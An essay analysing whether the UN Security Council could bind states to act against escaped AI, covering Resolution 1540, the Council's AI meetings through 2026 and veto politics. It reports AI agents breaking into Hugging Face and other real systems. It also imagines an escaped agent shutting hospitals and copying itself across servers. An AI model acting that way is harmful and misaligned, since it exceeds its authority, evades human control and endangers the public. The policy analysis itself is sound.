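In *New technologies and AI*, Punzi (2024) wants the resolution to cover AI's effects on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. She describes AI systems that deliver such weapons, AI that makes them easier to build, and generative AI that might become a weapon of mass destruction itself, for instance by spreading false material that destabilises a society. The last idea greatly broadens the term, and a government could easily use the broader definition against its critics.

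Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* is mainly about AI-enabled weapons in the hands of armed groups. Her example is a Turkish-made drone that may have attacked targets in Libya in 2020 without human intervention, though others dispute this. A drone that picks its own targets is not necessarily rogue, because the people who launched it may have wanted it to do that.

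Punzi and Nicolini disagree about how far Resolution 1540 already covers AI. The resolution applies to "means of delivery", which include unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Punzi thinks this already covers an autonomous system built for that purpose. Nicolini replies that AI improves delivery systems but is not itself a delivery system. Both can be right, because the resolution would cover a drone built to spread a pathogen whatever software it ran, but would not cover the same software in a crop sprayer.

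Neither reading of Resolution 1540 covers an escaped AI agent that attacks power grids, because the resolution is limited to weapons of mass destruction. It might apply if the agent were trying to obtain a pathogen, but its duties concern "non-State actors", by which the drafters meant people and organisations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a broader case for AI non-proliferation through control of chips, weights and models, but its main target is also rogue people.

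Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why even these narrower proposals would be hard to carry out. In 2020 the United States tried to control certain software for analysing satellite and other geographic images. Companies such as ride-hailing services objected that the criteria described a common image-recognition technique. A buyer can also retrain a civilian model for military use, so officials learn little from the purpose stated on an export licence. Software can cross borders by email, and a buyer can rent computing abroad without importing hardware.

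Kim concludes that officials would have to judge AI exports mainly by who the buyer is. Governments disagree about which buyers are dangerous, so they could gradually come to use a regime aimed at terrorists and smugglers against rival states. Some governments raised a similar fear in 2004, and AI controls would give them more reason for it.

Nicolini sets out two ways to change the law. The Council could amend Resolution 1540, which would use duties and a committee that states already know. However, this could stretch the mandate too far and provoke resistance from technologically advanced states. Alternatively, the Council could adopt a new resolution on AI and other emerging technologies. This would fit the subject better but could take years to negotiate. A new resolution is more suitable for rogue AI, because the problem extends beyond weapons of mass destruction and most of the duties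 would fall on hosts and developers.

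## Would the permanent members let such a mandate pass?

In late 2026 the permanent members would probably not have let such a mandate pass. The United States had told the Security Council that it wanted no new global structure to constrain AI, and Russia wanted governments to discuss the subject in other forums. France and Britain favoured common rules. China did too, but objected to a few countries writing them. Support from three of the five is not enough, because any permanent member can veto a resolution. A disaster might change their minds within weeks, as the September 11 attacks did, but a lot would depend on whose AI had caused it.

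### The first three meetings

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to Security Council Report. The speakers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China Daily (2023) reported that China proposed five principles for governing AI, and that Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body.

The United States called the second meeting, in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. He said AI could threaten international peace and security, for instance by making cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. That comes close to the finding the Council would need under Article 39. Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace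 and security*, thanked Blinken for American leadership on governing AI, including the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. But China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI is "not a cake for a small group of people" and that a few countries should not decide how the world governs it, according to Zhang (2024) in *China's envoy*.

By the third meeting, on 24 September 2025, Donald Trump was president and the American position had changed. South Korea had made the debate the main event of its month chairing the Council, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Yoshua Bengio told members that AI might come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that they should plan for this even if it was unlikely. He also said that countries may not trust each other, so any agreement would need technology to verify it,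 according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for less than five minutes. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* sums up his message as a refusal to let the UN dictate American AI policy. China's vice foreign minister called for an urgent consensus on global governance, according to his ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

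None of these meetings led to a resolution. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, which was about to leave the Council, issued a joint statement on AI with Denmark, France and Greece. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center notes that the statement took no position on how to govern AI, which she attributes to divisions over whether the Council should have any role in governing it. France was the only permanent member to sign. Slovenia may not have sought everyone's signature, but only four of the fifteen members backed a non-binding call for states to work together on emerging risks.

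### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France convened the fourth meeting during the General Assembly's busiest week. It was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

By the time the Council met, AI agents had already got into real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, taking about 17,600 actions over five days. Stanciuc also lists an earlier OpenAI incident in May and four cases in which Anthropic's models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June.

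Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Bengio said the summer's incidents would have been crimes if a person had committed them. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race, and said they could slow down if they chose.

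Amodei and Altman asked for more than the Council was likely to agree to. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to check what a model can do and whether other states are keeping their promises. Altman asked for common standards for measuring risk and secure channels for governments and operators of essential services to share information about new threats.

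Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was the most sceptical of tight control. He warned against science-fiction imagery and against leaving powerful AI in a few hands. His company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). But he too wanted global standards for disclosing AI incidents. All four speakers asked for better incident reporting, so it is probably the easiest starting point for a resolution.

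The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom at the start of the nuclear age. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he urged states to write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise that people can misuse for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the companies' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027, and to seek a single set of global safety standards.

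Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology, Borenstein and Peltz reported. Earlier that month he had said warnings that AI might threaten humanity's existence were false, and a UN spokesman had answered that the risks were very real, according to the Russian news agency TASS.

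Fu Cong said all countries should be free to choose their AI technology. He warned against forming an "us-vs.-them clique" and forcing others to take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also criticised unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models, as China does.

### Russia's objections and its own text

Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, objected to handling the issue in the Security Council. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026), he said Western states dominate the Council and would probably use it to impose a self-interested approach on everyone, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard. He wanted governments to discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks in the UN's new cybersecurity forum and military AI in an expert group in Geneva, which had agreed on a report about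 autonomous weapons earlier in September.

The complaint makes more sense as an appeal to governments without a veto than as a description of Russia's own situation, since Russia can veto anything the Western members propose. Repkin accepted that humans must control AI, and he named "timely intervention and deactivation" among the ways to do it, but he said each state should decide how. A resolution that required states to be able to shut down an escaped system, but let them choose the method, would be hard for Russia to oppose on the grounds he gave.

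In November Russia submitted its own text to the General Assembly, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. According to Kommersant (2026), the text does not cover military uses of AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. It also supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and its annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the Assembly created in August 2025.

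The Assembly's Second Committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives these figures from the UN press release, while Kommersant reports 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. More governments voted against this mild, non-binding draft or abstained than supported it, which suggests that they were voting partly on who had proposed it.

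### Washington talks to Beijing

The United States has been more willing to discuss AI with China directly. Before Xi Jinping's state visit in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that might affect national security. After the summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for such incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

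Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Neither government has promised much, but the talks suggest that Washington objects less to agreements about dangerous AI than to the UN writing or supervising them. A resolution that created no new body would avoid part of that objection. It would still be a global rule, and Kratsios said in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

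### How 2026 differs from 2001

Four conditions helped Resolution 1373 through the Council: a shared enemy, a low cost to the permanent members, a vague text and a shock.

No Council member would defend an AI system that had completely escaped, so the permanent members might unite against it. Until then, the system is a company's product, which the company's government has reasons to protect, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. In 2001 no permanent member had a comparable stake in Al-Qaida.

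A mandate would also burden some governments more than others. The table shows what each government could gain from a mandate and what it would probably resist. The entries are judgements based on the speeches and on where the main AI companies are.

| Permanent member | Possible gain | What it would probably resist |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign hosts would have to shut down stolen or escaped American models | Binding tests for its companies, or a UN body that supervises them |
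| China | A formal say in rules that American companies must follow | Limits on open models, or chip tracking that helps enforce American export controls |
| Russia | Influence over a technology in which other countries lead | Limits on military AI, or Western experts judging its compliance |
| France and the United Kingdom | The common rules they have asked for | Little, unless the rules held back their own AI companies |

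A narrow mandate would burden the five permanent members very little. If the Council ordered states only to cut off an escaped system after an official notice and to warn one another, companies could keep developing whatever they liked. Rules on testing and security before release would be a much greater burden, but they would also do the most to prevent an escape.

Leaving the key term vague would do less to win the permanent members' support than it did in 2001. Resolution 1373 did not define "terrorist", which suited all of them because each could apply the word to its own enemies. With AI, a loose definition might let a rival accuse a government's leading company of running a rogue system. The drafters could avoid this by letting each state judge its own companies, but a state could then declare that every system on its territory was under control.

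The fourth condition was missing altogether. The incidents of 2026 embarrassed companies and alarmed experts, but there had been no AI disaster on the scale of September 11.

### Three situations

The next table gives estimates of what the Council could do in three situations, ordered from the mildest step to the one that would require the most from the permanent members.

| Council action | No major incident | Disaster traced to no state | Disaster traced to a permanent member's company |
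|---|---|---|---|
| Meet and hear experts | Already routine | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| Presidential statement | Possible, in general terms | Very likely | Likely if it names no company |
| Resolution that only appeals to states | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| Binding duties to shut down an escaped system and warn others | Very unlikely | More likely than not | Possible if the company's home government helps write them |
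| Binding duties to test models and protect weights | Very unlikely | Unlikely at first | Unlikely unless the home government has already imposed similar rules |

**Without a major incident**, the Council will probably keep talking about AI. A permanent member cannot veto a meeting, because the decision to hold one is procedural and needs only nine votes. A presidential statement needs every member's agreement. Wording on technology caused tension even in the talks on the September 2026 statement about terrorism, according to Global Issues. The members could perhaps agree that humans should keep control of AI and that states should tell each other about serious incidents. They would be less likely to agree that AI threatens the peace, since that finding could allow binding measures later.

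**In the second situation**, an agent built from a heavily modified model shuts down hospitals in a dozen countries. Hundreds of people die, nobody can find who released it, and copies keep appearing on new servers. No government would gain from keeping the agent running, and every government would want the others to switch off the copies on their territory. A short order requiring this could pass quickly. The Council could avoid the argument about legislating for all states by limiting the order to this one system. It could add general duties later.

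But the culprit might not stay unknown for long, because investigators could probably tell which company had trained the original model. American officials would be tempted to blame China's policy of releasing weights if it was an open Chinese model, and China could blame poor security in California if it was a stolen American one. Council members would then argue about origins, as they did over COVID-19, when the Council took more than three months to agree even on an appeal for a ceasefire. The sponsors would have the best chance if they got a vote before that argument began.

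**In the third situation**, everyone knows from the start whose company is responsible, and its government could veto any resolution that condemned or penalised the company. The summer's incidents were similar on a small scale, since the agents came from an American company and the United States still opposed new global rules. That opposition is only weak evidence of what it would do after a disaster, because a president would face far more pressure from voters who had lost relatives than after a break-in at Hugging Face.

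Such a government might even prefer a general rule, because it would shift attention from one company to the whole industry. Pakistan accepted Resolution 1540 just months after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, once the sponsors had added the word "henceforth" to exclude past conduct. An AI resolution could likewise exclude past conduct and name no company.

The home government might also tighten its own law first and then want its companies' foreign competitors to face the same costs. The United States did this with bribery. In 1977 it barred its companies from bribing foreign officials, and it then pressed other rich countries to follow, which they did in a 1997 convention. The incentive would be the same for AI. Twenty years would be far too slow, but a binding resolution could extend the rule to other countries immediately.

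The nationality of the company responsible would matter a good deal. If an American company caused the disaster, the United States could write the draft, as it did in 2001, and China would have to decide whether to veto rules that would bind American companies as well as its own. If a Chinese company caused it, Washington would probably demand access and evidence, and Beijing would have strong reasons to refuse both. A general resolution would then be harder to get, because China would suspect that each duty was a disguised punishment.

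### Would a shock be enough?

The NYU Center on International Cooperation concludes that a new Council body or agenda item on AI would need more consensus among the permanent members than exists. It recommends adapting the Council's existing tools by holding regular briefings on AI, paying closer attention to AI in work on particular countries, and making wider use of expert groups. The centre expects permanent members to resist rules on military AI, and thinks the Council could more easily start by using AI in its own work on preventing conflict and keeping the peace.

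This is convincing as a description of 2026, and all the evidence from September supports it. The adaptations are worth making whatever happens next, because members who had heard regular briefings would understand a crisis faster. The centre also suggests that governments help to form customary law by repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control" in debates. That may work for governments that agree, but a state that persistently objects to a custom can avoid being bound by it, and the United States has been objecting loudly.

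But today's lack of consensus is a poor predictor of what the Council would do in the weeks after a disaster. In early September 2001, few people would have predicted that it was about to order every state to rewrite its criminal law. American policy on AI has also changed quickly before, as the result of an election. Blinken told the Council that AI could threaten peace, and nine months later Kratsios told it to stay out of AI policy. A catastrophe could reverse that change.

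There are good reasons to doubt that the permanent members would agree as they did in 2001, though. They cooperate much less now, and some would conclude from an AI attack that they needed more powerful AI of their own. Delangue's experience partly supports this conclusion, because he used AI to fight off the agents and restrictions on American tools got in his way. A government that reasoned this way might accept a duty to shut down rogue systems but reject any limit on building stronger ones.

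A shock would therefore be more likely to produce the narrow mandate than the broad one. The mandate might also be flawed, because drafters in a hurry would probably leave out safeguards, as they did in 2001. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing on a text in advance, as Chatham House recommends, even if they cannot yet adopt it.

### Ways around a veto

The most promising way to avoid a veto is for the United States and China to agree first and then take their agreement to the Council. The United States and Russia did something similar over Syria's chemical weapons. Russia had vetoed three earlier drafts on Syria, but after a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, it agreed with the United States on a plan to destroy the government's stockpile. They announced the plan on 14 September, and on 27 September all fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 2118, which made the plan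 binding on Syria.

An AI mandate could begin with the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have already announced. The Council could extend it to all states by ordering them to keep a contact point and warn others of an escaped AI system. France and Britain would probably support this. Russia could still veto it, but it would be opposing China as well as the West over a principle about which forum should handle AI. Elected members might object that two powers were legislating for everyone, as several governments did over Resolution 1540. China would find it awkward to defend a two-country deal after years of criticizing rule-making by small groups. An open debate before the vote would address some of these objections.

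The Syrian case also shows how enforcement can fail. Russia and the United States were disarming a third country, and when investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons again, Russia and China vetoed sanctions in 2017. In an AI agreement, the two powers would be regulating their own companies, and each could veto any finding that it had cheated. Bengio's call for verification technology matters because each country would need to be able to check the other without relying on a Council vote.

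No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Under its "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 1950, the Assembly can meet in emergency session when a veto stops the Council from acting, and recommend measures to all states. Since 2022 it has also met to debate every veto, so a permanent member that blocked action on a rogue AI would face complaints from other governments. Interest in AI is high in the Assembly, where 128 of the 194 speakers in the 2026 general debate raised the subject, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

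The Assembly's recommendations would not oblige a cloud company's home state to do anything. But the Assembly could pay for an expert team to help governments that ask for help, and no permanent member could veto that. The November vote shows how hard it might be to get wide agreement even in the Assembly, particularly if a permanent member sponsors the text.

A treaty could contain much more detail than a resolution and would have firmer consent behind it, but it binds only the states that join. If the treaty could enter into force without the United States and China, it might cover very few of the most capable models. If it required both to ratify, each would in effect have a veto, and the nuclear test ban treaty shows how long such a requirement can delay entry into force.

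Governments could also copy FATF, which works without a treaty. A group of willing states could set standards for AI developers and data centres, review one another, and name those that fell short. Britain's year at the head of the G20 would be an obvious time to propose this. But the G20 works by consensus and includes all five permanent members, so a smaller group might have to start alone. FATF gets its leverage from banks, and an AI group would need similar leverage over chips, cloud computing or customers. Europe has many of the customers, but much of the rest is in the United States and China.
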